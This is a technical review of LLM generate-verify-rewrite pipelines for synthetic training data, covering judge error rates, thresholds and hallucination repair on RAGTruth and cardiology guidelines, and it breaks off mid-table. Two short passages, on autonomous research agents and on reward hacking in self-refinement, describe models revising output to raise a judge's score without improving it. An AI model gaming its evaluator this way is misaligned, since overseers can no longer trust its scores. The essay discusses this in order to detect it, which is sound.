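In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used written criteria tailored to each question to build a test, which they prohibit using as training data. The test measures whether a pretrained model gives a good answer a higher probability than a subtly flawed one, and they use the results to predict how well the model will do after further training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes both answers and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 verifies them.

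The verifier checks the good answer against every criterion. For a question about cardiac arrest, one criterion is that the answer gives the correct depth for chest compressions, 2 to 2.4 inches. If the answer fails any criterion, the verifier explains why, and the generator revises the answer until the verifier judges that it meets them all. The revision prompt lists the criteria the answer already meets and tells the generator not to change the parts that meet them. This is a sensible guard against errors introduced by rewriting, but it protects only content that a criterion covers.

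The flawed answer goes through a similar loop, but it must break a chosen set of one to five criteria, satisfy all the others and be about as long as the good answer. Li and colleagues first tried a simpler method, rewriting only the relevant passage of a good answer to contain an error. Pretrained models of very different sizes then picked the intact answer about 80% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to visible signs of editing, such as abrupt changes of tone and broken references. Repairing single sentences in training data could leave similar signs.

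### What a sample of 100 can show

The finished set contains 28,683 items. Li and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 by hand and agreed with the pipeline's labels on 92.

This is enough to rule out a badly broken pipeline. The 95% confidence interval for 92 out of 100 runs from about 85% to 96%. Applied to the whole set, that is between 1,200 and 4,300 wrong items, with a best guess of 2,300. The sample gives only a rough estimate for each of the four fields it covers: medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. If each field had 25 items and 23 were right, the interval for that field would run from 75% to 98%.

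The 92% is the share of items in which reviewers found that the good answer met its criteria and the flawed one broke the intended criteria. An invented reference that no criterion mentions would pass, so the figure also isn't an accuracy rate for the statements in the answers. The good answers taken alone may score higher than 92%, because an item also fails if its flawed answer doesn't break the intended criteria.

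The reviewers were the paper's authors, who all had or were pursuing doctorates in computer science. They can tell whether an answer states a particular compression depth, but are less equipped to notice an error in a neighboring sentence about drug doses. The sample also came only from items that the pipeline had kept, so it can't show how many sound answers the verifier needlessly sent back for revision.

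### Keeping a rewrite only if it wins

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of an answer instead of applying a threshold. A single model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, criticizes an answer, rewrites it in light of the criticism, and then compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it prefers the rewrite, the next round starts from that version. The loop ends when the model prefers the old version, or after ten rounds.

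To see what the comparison step adds, they ran the pipeline without it, so that every rewrite replaced the version before. GPT-4 then chose between the results. After one or two rounds it preferred the version from the full pipeline about half the time, which is what chance would give. With more rounds, the figure rose to as much as 72.5%. (The paper's introduction puts it at 74%.)

The benefit seems to come from stopping the rewriting in time. Without a judge, the answers kept getting longer, and the fifth rewrite beat the second in only 33% of comparisons. With the judge, the fifth rewrite won 81% of comparisons, but that figure overstates the benefit because a fifth rewrite exists only where the judge had already approved five in a row.

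Cayir and colleagues processed a data set of 78,000 questions, most of which got only one or two rewrites. The judge made no visible difference in that range, so for most of this data, rewriting once or twice and then stopping would probably have worked as well and used less compute.

The judge is also least reliable when it decides to stop. Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons with the answers in random order. It always confirmed that the first rewrite beat the original, but its agreement with its own earlier choices fell to 80% within four rewrites, and to near 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the rejected one. The decision to stop is therefore close to random. If that's right, then once rewriting has stopped helping, about half of the answers still get another rewrite and about a quarter get a second. These extra rewrites waste a little money when the goal is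 better style, but in factual text each one could also introduce an error.

### When to stop

Two recent pipelines for training models to use software tools set much lower limits on regeneration. *ToolLoop* (2026) checks each stage of an example separately, gives feedback as specific as "unmatched closing bracket", and discards the example after three failed retries. *RODS* (2026) first runs automatic checks, including re-executing every function call in a fresh simulated environment. A judge reads the example only after these checks, and a rejected example gets at most one rewrite.

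| Pipeline | The loop stops when | What the text must match |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | all three checks pass, or after five cycles | the original's label and the permitted changes |
| Amiruddin | all nine checks pass | nine rubrics, two of them about facts |
| Li and colleagues | the verifier accepts every criterion | criteria written for the question |
| Cayir and colleagues | the judge prefers the old version, or after ten rounds | nothing fixed; it must beat the previous version |
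| *ToolLoop* | all checks pass, or after three retries | the user's request and the tool's format |
| *RODS* | the judge accepts, or after one rewrite | the request and the state of the simulated environment |

The low limits look wiser. In both pipelines that report results by round, most of the gains come from the first attempts, and later rounds add less while the risk that the judge wrongly passes a draft keeps growing. Comparing each version with the one before has a further drawback for factual data, because a draft can win by being better written even if it repeats an invented date from the previous version.

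### Which of these loops measure faithfulness

The two tool-use pipelines check faithfulness in a narrow sense, by comparing the values in a function call with something outside the generated text. If the user asks for a flight on May 3 and the call contains May 5, the example should fail. Amiruddin's check of numbers against evidence may also check faithfulness in prose, depending on what counts as evidence.

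Rad and colleagues use the same feedback loop for a different purpose. They allow changes that add irrelevant information, so an invented detail can help a variation pass. Li and colleagues test factuality only when a criterion states a fact. Cayir and colleagues include accuracy in their criteria, but their judge is given only the question and the two answers, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

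*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of how much it matters to give the judge the source. A judge given only an answer found no error in three runs, but it flagged the answer when it was also given the three source passages. Using a better judge didn't make up for the missing source, even at 10 to 17 times the price of the cheapest one tested.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the most direct check of text against its source among these pipelines, but no loop for regenerating passages that fail. The developers rephrased factual text for pretraining so that the model would meet the same facts in different wordings, then compared the meaning of each rephrased passage with its source. The report doesn't give a passing threshold or specify how the comparison works. If the comparison uses embeddings,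 it could easily miss a changed number, for the same reason that BERTScore does.

Rephrasing helped the model learn facts. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, an early version of the model scored 23.76% after ten passes over the original text and 28.94% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. But the experiment didn't test rephrasing without the fidelity check, so the check's contribution is unknown. The developers still list reducing hallucinations as a key challenge for this kind of data.

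*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes an older pipeline that is closer to Refine-n-Judge. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a model criticized and improved its own drafts, guided by rubrics on reasoning and factual accuracy. The report describes no comparison with a source at this step, so the step aims at factuality rather than faithfulness. The developers did pay close attention to the sources, and found that minor errors in the source text could badly damage the documents generated from it.

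### Why the judge's approval is weak evidence

When the same judge writes the feedback and grades the result, any problem it misses in the first draft never reaches the generator, and it will probably miss the same problem in the last draft. Li and colleagues' showcase example includes such a case. A hospital pharmacist asks about an antibiotic for an elderly patient, and one criterion requires the answer to ask about both local resistance patterns and institutional guidelines. The accepted answer asks only about resistance. The verifier's output identified the gap but passed the answer on the grounds that the criterion didn't require both, although it plainly does. Acceptance ended the loop, so allowing more rounds would not have helped.

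Repeated attempts also pile up the judge's mistakes. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers. For 800 of them the passage contains what is needed, and the answer is faithful. For the other 200 the passage lacks the information, and every attempt invents something. Suppose also that the judge passes all faithful answers and 10% of unfaithful ones:

| | Faithful, accepted | Unfaithful, accepted | Residual rate |
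|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 800 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Up to five attempts | 800 | 82 | 9.3% |

The yield rises from 82% to 88%, but all 62 extra items are faulty. Real loops do better because feedback fixes many answers. The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes on successive attempts are independent. If the judge always catches a certain kind of invention, more attempts do no harm. But the 10% chance of passing a faulty answer could also grow from round to round, since each instruction gives the generator more information about what the judge accepts.

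Using the same model to generate and judge, as Rad and colleagues and Cayir and colleagues did, makes matters worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, warns that an agent that revises its work to satisfy a judge from its own model family can improve what the judge sees without improving the result. It recommends a check that the generator can't influence, such as running the code or taking a separate measurement. Li and colleagues at least used a generator and verifier from different companies.

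*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes a direct test for the problem. A model scores an essay and gives feedback on it over several rewrites, and people score the same versions by the same criteria. If the model's scores diverge from the human ones, the rewrites are raising the model's score without making the essay better for readers. A developer could have people score a modest sample from each round and limit the number of rounds to the point where the two sets of scores diverge.

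Judges may also exaggerate how much a rewrite helped. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred the refined version of a program in nearly all of 20 pairs, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times the rater's. With one rater and 20 pairs, it isn't clear which was wrong.

A regeneration loop can end with a pass on text that human raters would still want improved. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), subject experts compared original answers with versions that a model had rewritten from expert critiques. When they picked a rewrite as best, they still wanted improvements in 48% of cases, compared with 58% when they picked an original. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

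The most convincing result in Cayir and colleagues' paper needed no judge. They asked for the acronym of a given title, which is either right or wrong, and their loop got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt. Most factual text has no such answer key, but ordinary software can check parts of it, such as whether every number and name in a generated answer also appears in the source passage. This check will raise some false alarms, for instance when the answer adds up two figures, but it will flag an invented figure however much the answer has been rewritten to please the judge.

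## Choosing a threshold: repairing answers in the RAGTruth benchmark

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tested a repair pipeline that runs this kind of check on names, numbers and dates. They also compared their verifier with human annotations at seven thresholds, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported results at only one. The seven-threshold comparison shows how many unsupported claims the verifier accepts at each setting and how many supported ones it rejects. The threshold matters less than the quality of the drafts the verifier checks.

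The texts in this study are answers for users, not training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up passages and a model writes its answer from them. A generated training item also pairs a passage with a text that should stick to it, so the verifier's task is the same. However, removing a correct sentence from an answer may leave the user without something important, whereas a developer who loses a training item can usually generate another from a different passage. Developers can therefore often use a stricter threshold.

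### The answers and the three repairs

*RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported words by hand. These marks measure faithfulness rather than factuality. The answers come from question answering, summarization, and data-to-text (writing prose from structured data such as a restaurant's listing).

Mulakkayala and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to pick out suspicious answers among the 2,700 in the test set. It flagged 916, and annotators had marked hallucinations in 740 of them. It missed 203 faulty answers, about 11% of the 1,784 it did not flag. The pipeline repaired only flagged answers, so no choice of claim threshold could have fixed the ones the model missed.

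A rule-based program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, then read each claim with the full source and judged whether the source supported it. The score compares the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Yes" and "No":

support = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

With 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.2 on "No", for example, the score is 0.75. Claims below 0.50 went to repair, which was 3,014 of them, or 38%. The study compared three repairs:

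- Deletion removes the claim.
- Substitution replaces the claim with the most similar fragment of the source, or deletes it if the fragment fails a check.
- Rewriting has a smaller Qwen model reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the pipeline tries substitution and then deletion.

The check looks for names, numbers and dates that aren't in the source, and the verifier scores the edited text again.

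In one news summary example, the source says that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. The generated claim includes this but adds that she was arrested on March 26, which the source doesn't support, and the verifier gave the whole claim a score of 0.00. Deletion removed both the arrest date and the prison term. Substitution replaced the claim with the source's sentence about the 15 years, and rewriting produced a shorter claim that she could face 15 years in prison. Deletion lost the correct fact only because the splitter had left two facts in one claim, so finer splitting would let deletion remove fewer correct facts.

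Substitution can also go badly wrong by changing the subject. In one restaurant description, the pipeline replaced an unsupported claim about the ambiance with a sentence saying that the menu was too scattered and overwhelming. The new sentence is faithful to the source but doesn't mention the ambiance. In a question-and-answer pair, a swap like this could leave a faithful statement that doesn't answer the question.

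The rewriting step deleted more than half of the flagged claims. Of the 3,014, it kept 913 rewrites and 459 substitutions, and deleted the other 1,642.

### What each threshold lets through

To test the verifier, Mulakkayala and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if it overlapped any words that the annotators had marked. They managed to match 6,921 claims to positions in the original answers, and 1,206 of these (17.4%) were unsupported. The residual rates below follow from their counts:

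| Threshold | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Claims accepted | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 (79%) | 1,098 (19%) | 4,871 | 5.2% |
| 0.40 | 1,025 (85%) | 1,472 (26%) | 4,424 | 4.1% |
| 0.50 | 1,035 (86%) | 1,549 (27%) | 4,337 | 3.9% |
| 0.70 | 1,059 (88%) | 1,800 (31%) | 4,062 | 3.6% |
| 0.90 | 1,098 (91%) | 2,217 (39%) | 3,606 | 3.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 lowers the residual rate from 5.2% to 3.0% but doubles the number of supported claims that the gate wrongly flags. For each additional unsupported claim it catches, the gate flags 5.4 more supported claims as the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and 10.6 more as it rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

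A developer with millions of web pages to draw on can give up eleven sound claims to keep out one invented claim, but one working from a few hundred clinical guidelines may not want to. The F1 score is highest at 0.10, the lowest threshold tested, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it is a poor guide for either developer.

The threshold has a modest effect because the verifier scores most claims near 0 or 1. It gave 2,050 claims a score below 0.10 and 3,606 claims a score of at least 0.90. Moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 changes the verdict on only 18% of the claims, and moving it from 0.40 to 0.60 changes 3%.

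The verifier's scores aren't reliable as probabilities. A score below 0.10 should mean that a claim is almost certainly unsupported, but the annotators had marked only 46% of those claims as unsupported. The verifier is better at ranking claims. Given one unsupported and one supported claim, it scores the unsupported one lower about 88% of the time.

As in *Averaging Bias*, some of the apparent false alarms are probably real faults that the annotators missed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, rechecked the RAGTruth test answers and found hallucinations in 676 that were originally unmarked, nearly 40% of all the unmarked answers. In one case, an illness affected 100 people according to the source, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. Two of the paper's authors reviewed only the answers on which a model had disagreed with the original labels,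 so the new labels may be skewed toward errors a model can detect. Still, mistakes like the passenger count are obvious once someone points them out.

Missing labels would make both the verifier's precision and the residual rate look too low. If 5% of the accepted claims counted as supported were actually unsupported, the residual rate at a threshold of 0.50 would be nearly 9% instead of 3.9%.

Changing the judge also changes the trade-off. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the open-weight model GLM-4.7 in their own detector, recall on the relabeled answers rose from 0.92 to 0.99 and precision fell from 0.78 to 0.66. A developer who changes judges therefore has to measure the error rates again, even if the threshold stays the same.

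### A formula for the residual rate

The residual rate depends on three numbers: *h*, the share of claims that are faulty before the gate; *r*, the recall; and *f*, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound claims that the judge flags. Faulty claims that pass the gate make up h(1 − r) of all claims. Sound claims that pass make up (1 − h)(1 − f). Dividing the faulty ones by everything that passes gives:

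residual rate = h(1 − r) ÷ [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

At the threshold of 0.50, *h* is 0.174 and *r* is 0.858. The gate flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported claims, so *f* is 0.271:

- faulty and accepted: 0.174 × 0.142 = 0.025
- sound and accepted: 0.826 × 0.729 = 0.602
- residual rate: 0.025 ÷ 0.627, or about 3.9%

The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of faulty claims for each sound one:

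odds after the gate = odds before the gate × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f)

At a threshold of 0.50, the last factor is 0.19, so the gate divides the odds of a fault by about five, regardless of how faulty the drafts are. It divides them by about four at 0.10 and by about seven at 0.90.

Generators differ far more than that. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the share of answers with a hallucination in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. In odds, that is a 23-fold difference, while moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 changes the odds less than twofold. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that a developer with a high residual rate should look at the generator first. (When faults are very rare, the residual rate is low under almost any gate, but most flags are false alarms.)

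### More rounds and harder sources

Suppose every failed claim is redrafted, each new draft is as likely to be faulty as the first, and the judge's errors on different drafts are independent. At a threshold of 0.50, the gate passes 62.7% of the first drafts, and 3.9% of those are faulty. The remaining 37.3% are redrafted, and the gate again passes 62.7% of the new drafts, of which 3.9% are faulty.

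The yield after *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.627)ⁿ, which is 86% after two rounds, 95% after three and 99% after five. More rounds produce more data of the same quality, because the residual rate stays at 3.9%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a similar result for systems that draw several answers to a question and submit one that a verifier accepts. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. Drawing more answers raises only the first factor.

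For a hard source, such as a passage full of similar dates, the share of faulty claims might be 0.6. With the same judge and threshold:

residual rate = 0.6 × 0.142 ÷ (0.6 × 0.142 + 0.4 × 0.729), or about 23%

Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers this only to 18%. To reach 3.9% without more false alarms, the verifier would have to catch 98% of the faulty claims instead of 86%.

When a collection mixes easy and hard sources, the residual rate rises with more rounds, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. If 800 of 1,000 claims come from ordinary sources (*h* = 0.174) and 200 from hard ones (*h* = 0.6), the rate goes from 6.4% after one round to 7.4% after five. The overall increase is small, but 14% of the claims that first pass in the fifth round are faulty.

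Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in real training data. They generated solutions to math problems, kept those that an automatic verifier accepted, and had people check a sample. For problems where two attempts produced one accepted and one rejected solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The share rose to 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts to get both, and to 49% for those that needed five to eight. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, marked only 12.6% of the last group as wrong, so a second automatic check would have missed most of the errors. The error rates for math may not carry over to faithfulness, but the rise matches the calculation. A developer can easily store the number of attempts with each item, then inspect or drop the items that took many.

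If errors do enough harm, it may be better not to use the generator at all. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculated this for programming tasks with imperfect tests. When accepting a wrong program did ten times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model.

A developer might also have several judges vote, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on the math benchmark MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote accepts more of these answers than a single judge would. Whether precision falls depends on how many more correct answers the vote also accepts. Precision fell on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

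### When feedback improves the draft

So far every draft has been a fresh attempt. Telling the generator which claim failed should make the next draft less faulty, which also lowers the residual rate. If this feedback cuts the share of faulty claims on the hard source from 0.6 to 0.3, the residual rate falls from 23% among first drafts that pass to 8% among second drafts that pass.

There is a limit to how far repeated revision can go. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive it from two numbers: the chance that a correct answer stays correct when a model revises it (call it *keep*) and the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct (*fix*). Accuracy moves toward a ceiling:

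ceiling = fix ÷ (1 − keep + fix)

accuracy after *t* rounds = ceiling − (keep − fix)ᵗ × (ceiling − initial accuracy)

If *keep* is 0.95 and *fix* is 0.30, the ceiling is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 86%. If 60% of a source's first drafts are faulty, 44% are faulty after one revision, 34% after two and 27% after three, and the share never falls below 14%. Better first drafts reach the ceiling sooner but don't raise it. The predicted curves closely matched the accuracy of real models over five rounds, but those models were only given the question again, without outside feedback.

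Yang's model assumes that every answer gets revised in every round. A gated loop should do better because it leaves the answers that pass unchanged. But at a threshold of 0.50, the verifier in the RAGTruth study flagged 1,549 supported claims along with 1,035 unsupported ones, so by the annotators' labels three out of five repairs had nothing to fix and could only do harm. Under these conditions, a rewriter fixes more claims than it spoils only if it fixes faulty claims at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils sound ones. A decent rewriter should manage that easily, but a small one working on specialist text might not.

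The faults that survive feedback are often the ones the judge misses, so its recall may fall from one draft to the next. If 30% of second drafts are faulty and recall drops from 0.86 to 0.60, the residual rate is 19%, not much better than the original 23%. Measuring recall only on first drafts would not reveal this drop, so the human-labeled sample should include revised text.

### Correct content lost along the way

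The initial detector flagged 176 answers in which the annotators found no faults. The pipeline edited 83.5% of these clean answers, compared with 98.1% of the faulty ones. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. The 176 answers kept 74.6% of their text with deletion and 90.0% with rewriting. Some of these edits may have removed real faults that the annotators missed, but Mulakkayala and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how many.

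A false-alarm rate of 27% per claim is enough to explain edits on this scale. The average answer has 8.7 claims, and if all of them are sound, the chance that a verifier wrongly flags at least one is about 94% (1 − 0.729^8.7).

This is a bigger problem for training data when the gate rejects an item because of a single failed claim. Of the 916 answers, only about 43 had no flagged claim, 29 of them clean and 14 faulty. This gate would therefore have rejected 95% of the answers, and a third of those it accepted would still have been faulty. The residual rate is so high because the detector had already selected these answers as suspicious, and 81% of them were faulty. If only 35% were faulty, as in the full test set, the same error rates would give a residual rate of about 6%. The yield would still be poor, since only one clean answer in six would pass.

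The same threshold of 0.50 also affected the tasks differently, sending 49.6% of the question-answering claims to repair but only 34.3% of the summarization claims. The median support score was 0.562 for question answering and 0.971 for summarization, so the threshold was close to the median for question answering but well below it for summarization.

One reason may be that many how-to answers consist of instructions, such as to scroll down to a section, and it is less clear when a source supports an instruction than when it supports a statement. *LEMON* (2026) used the same Qwen model to label RAGTruth answers and also found that the model mostly erred by flagging too much, especially in the list-like question-answering and data-to-text answers. A developer with several kinds of training items should therefore set a threshold for each kind, using labeled examples of that kind.

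A developer can set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method. The developer labels the claims in a set of sample texts and notes the highest score of any unsupported claim in each text. For a 95% target, the developer sets the threshold so that roughly 95% of those scores fall below it. If new texts resemble the samples, about 95% of them will then have no unsupported claims left.

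The method can remove every claim from most answers. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied it to answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of non-empty answers with full support rose from 65% to 89%, but only 17% of answers had any claims left. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, 51% of answers had claims left. The experiment calibrated on only 30 examples at a time, so the 95% target set the threshold at the highest of 30 scores, and one unusual example could determine it. The experiment also scored claims by text similarity, a weaker signal than a good verifier's judgment.

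The guarantee also often fails when the generator changes, so even a carefully calibrated threshold then needs recalibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated thresholds on claims from GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller open-weight models. Factuality often fell below the target, especially in math. In the same study, small entailment models matched or beat prompted language models as scorers on biographies while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

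### How much the repairs removed depends on the judge

To measure the repairs, Mulakkayala and colleagues had three models read every version of all 916 answers and mark unsupported passages. An answer counted as hallucinatory if the judge marked at least one passage. These are the shares of answers that each judge counted, with some cells worked out from the reductions in the paper:

| | Untouched | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
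|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text retained | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |

Deletion cut judged hallucination by 39.2 percentage points according to Qwen, 26.1 according to Llama and 4.3 according to Gemma. Rewriting cut it by 28.4, 20.9 and 1.5 points respectively. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with repairs that kept less text ranked higher. The ranking therefore gives limited information, because deleting every answer entirely would have ranked first.

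The reductions were largest when measured by Qwen, the same model that had served as the verifier. Qwen was therefore grading edits to claims it had flagged itself, which probably inflated the result. The reduction it measured for deletion also varied by type of text, from about 48 points on summaries and question answering to 34 on data-to-text, which made up 63% of the answers.

The judges agreed poorly with each other: Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, depending on the pair and the repair. On the untouched answers, their kappa with the human labels was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. They flagged most answers, including clean ones. Qwen passed 25.6% of the 176 clean answers, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%.

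Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that helps explain why the reductions differ so much. If a judge's error rates stay the same before and after the repair, then:

measured change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. Calculated from the published counts, the multiplier is about 0.24 for Qwen, 0.16 for Llama and 0.02 for Gemma. Gemma flags almost every answer, so even a large improvement in the answers would barely change how many it flags.

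But the error rates evidently changed. Qwen flagged 74% of the clean answers before any repair, so even if the repairs had removed every annotated fault and changed nothing else, it should still have flagged about 74% of the answers. After deletion it flagged 54%. Llama and Gemma also ended up below their rates for clean answers. Shorter answers may give a judge fewer chances to raise a false alarm, or deletion may have removed real faults that the annotators missed. Either way, the multiplier for untouched answers can't correct the figures for repaired ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that one set of error rates fits everything under comparison. Following that advice here would mean having people label a sample from each repair.

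Deletion can be checked without a judge because it adds no new text, so the original annotations still apply to what is left. Before deletion, 81% of the 916 answers were faulty. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier missed 171 of the unsupported claims, so at most 171 answers (19%) still contained one of them after deletion. The claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues couldn't match to the annotations would add a few more faulty answers. By the annotators' standard, deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by roughly 60 points, a much larger reduction than any of the three judges measured.

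## An audited check-and-rewrite loop on cardiology guidelines

Rewriting a claim, unlike deleting it, can add an error to a text. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) counted such errors in a loop that checks answers to cardiology questions and rewrites the claims that fail. They also checked by hand whether the verifier was right about each claim it flagged on its first pass.

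The loop fixed most of the errors it flagged, but a blind review by a clinician suggests that the verifier missed more errors than it caught. If the missed errors are included, the loop probably removed only about a third of the wrong claims, which is less than the roughly tenfold cut in hallucinated content that the paper reports.

### The guidelines and the loop

The loop corrects answers to clinical questions, not training data, but it has the same steps as the loops in earlier sections:

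1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer of six or seven sentences from memory, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. A search finds the five guideline passages most similar to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable and gives a one-sentence reason.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the new version goes back to step 2. The loop stops when no claim is refuted, or after three rewrites.

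The check flags only refuted claims. Unverifiable claims pass, so the check is looser than one that requires support for every claim. A developer who wants training text to be faithful to its source would have to reject unverifiable claims too.

The four guidelines come from the European Society of Cardiology and cover valve disease (2025), atrial fibrillation (2024), diseases of the heart muscle (2023) and prevention (2021). They suit an audit because they contain many exact cutoffs and a grade for every recommendation, so a reviewer can often compare a claim with one row of a table. Of the 160 questions, 60 ask for facts and 100 describe a patient, using details from published case reports. A practising internist reviewed all of them and corrected 40.

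Masimov and colleagues compared four search set-ups. The first searches 525 large passages, and the second searches 1,035 smaller ones in which each recommendation stands alone. The third searches only the small passages from the guideline that the question came from, and the fourth searches only those from the relevant section of that guideline. Each set-up ran three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same first answer.

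### What the 606 flags were

On the first pass, the verifier flagged 606 claims. The audit sorted them into four groups:

- 284 were true hallucinations, which contradict the guideline.
- 235 were verifier errors, where the claim agrees with the guideline.
- 50 were correct according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict them.
- 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

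Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flags were true hallucinations, depending on the set-up. A developer who trusted the verifier would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were. The section-limited search had the highest precision, but with about 150 flags per set-up, a six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Precision also depends on what the developer wants to catch. A claim that follows an old guideline is unfaithful to the current one, so for training data the 37 flags on such claims were right. Counting them as correct raises overall precision from 47% to 53%. If the source must support every claim, the 50 flagged claims from other sources should fail too, which raises precision to 61%.

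The count of verifier errors may be too high. The internist checked the claims that the audit had provisionally labeled as hallucinations and moved a few to another group. The paper describes no such check of the 235 claims labeled as verifier errors, so the internist's corrections could only lower the measured precision. A second judge model classified 113 of those 235 claims as contradicting the guideline. If it was right about all 113, precision would be 66%.

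The verifier flagged few of the correct claims, despite its low precision. It accepted 14,274 claims, so even if all 322 other flags were false alarms, it flagged only about 2% of the correct ones. Precision is low because GPT-5.4 makes so few errors that even this rate produces about as many false alarms as hits. In the RAGTruth study the rate was 27% at a threshold of 0.50, although that verifier flagged any unsupported claim, not only contradictions.

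Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, ran a very similar loop on medical guidelines. Precision was higher, at 66% to 100% across three sets of questions about cancer and one about neurology, and recall was 46% to 78%. Their verifier was GPT-4o, and its prompt included four worked examples, whereas the published prompt for the cardiology verifier has none.

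Adding examples lowered GPT-4o's precision and raised its recall, much as changing a score threshold would. Precision was 95% with no examples, 71% with one and 61% with four, while recall was 44%, 62% and 78%. Developers can therefore use the number of examples to adjust this trade-off when a verifier returns only a verdict and no score on which to set a cutoff.

Many of the 606 flags concern the same claim in different runs or set-ups. Grouping them leaves 160 distinct claims, of which 59 are hallucinations and 75 are verifier errors. The hallucinations were mostly near misses:

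| Error | Distinct hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a cutoff or dose | 25 |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 |
| Wrong formal grade for a recommendation or its evidence | 8 |
| Right statement, wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Reference to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the claim | 6 |

The first three rows make up 47 of the 59. A rule-based check like the one in the RAGTruth study might catch many of them if it also compared grades and phrases such as "should be considered". The check would have to use the right passage, though, because a neighboring recommendation often has a different number.

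### Running the check more than once

A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 hallucinations, depending on the set-up. Pooling the flags from three runs raised recall to between 71% and 80%. More than half of the hallucinations that each set-up caught were flagged in only one of its three runs.

The runs look almost independent. If each run has a 41.2% chance of flagging a given hallucination, three independent runs should catch 1 − (1 − 0.412)³ of them, or 80%, which is what the best set-up achieved. For the weakest set-up, the same calculation gives 73%, and it caught 71%.

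Some of this variation may come from the writer rather than the verifier. Each run seems to have started with a new answer from GPT-5.4, so if only one of the three answers contained an error, only one run could flag it. The paper doesn't separate the two effects. Training data is already written when it is checked, so repeated runs can help only if the verifier's results vary. A developer can measure that variation by running the verifier several times on the same stored text.

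There is some evidence that repeated checks of the same text would help. The four set-ups checked identical first answers, yet all four flagged only 31 of the 59 hallucinations, even with three runs each. But pooling their flags also pools their false alarms. These figures follow from the published counts, with all three runs combined:

| Flagged by | Distinct claims | True hallucinations | Precision | Recall |
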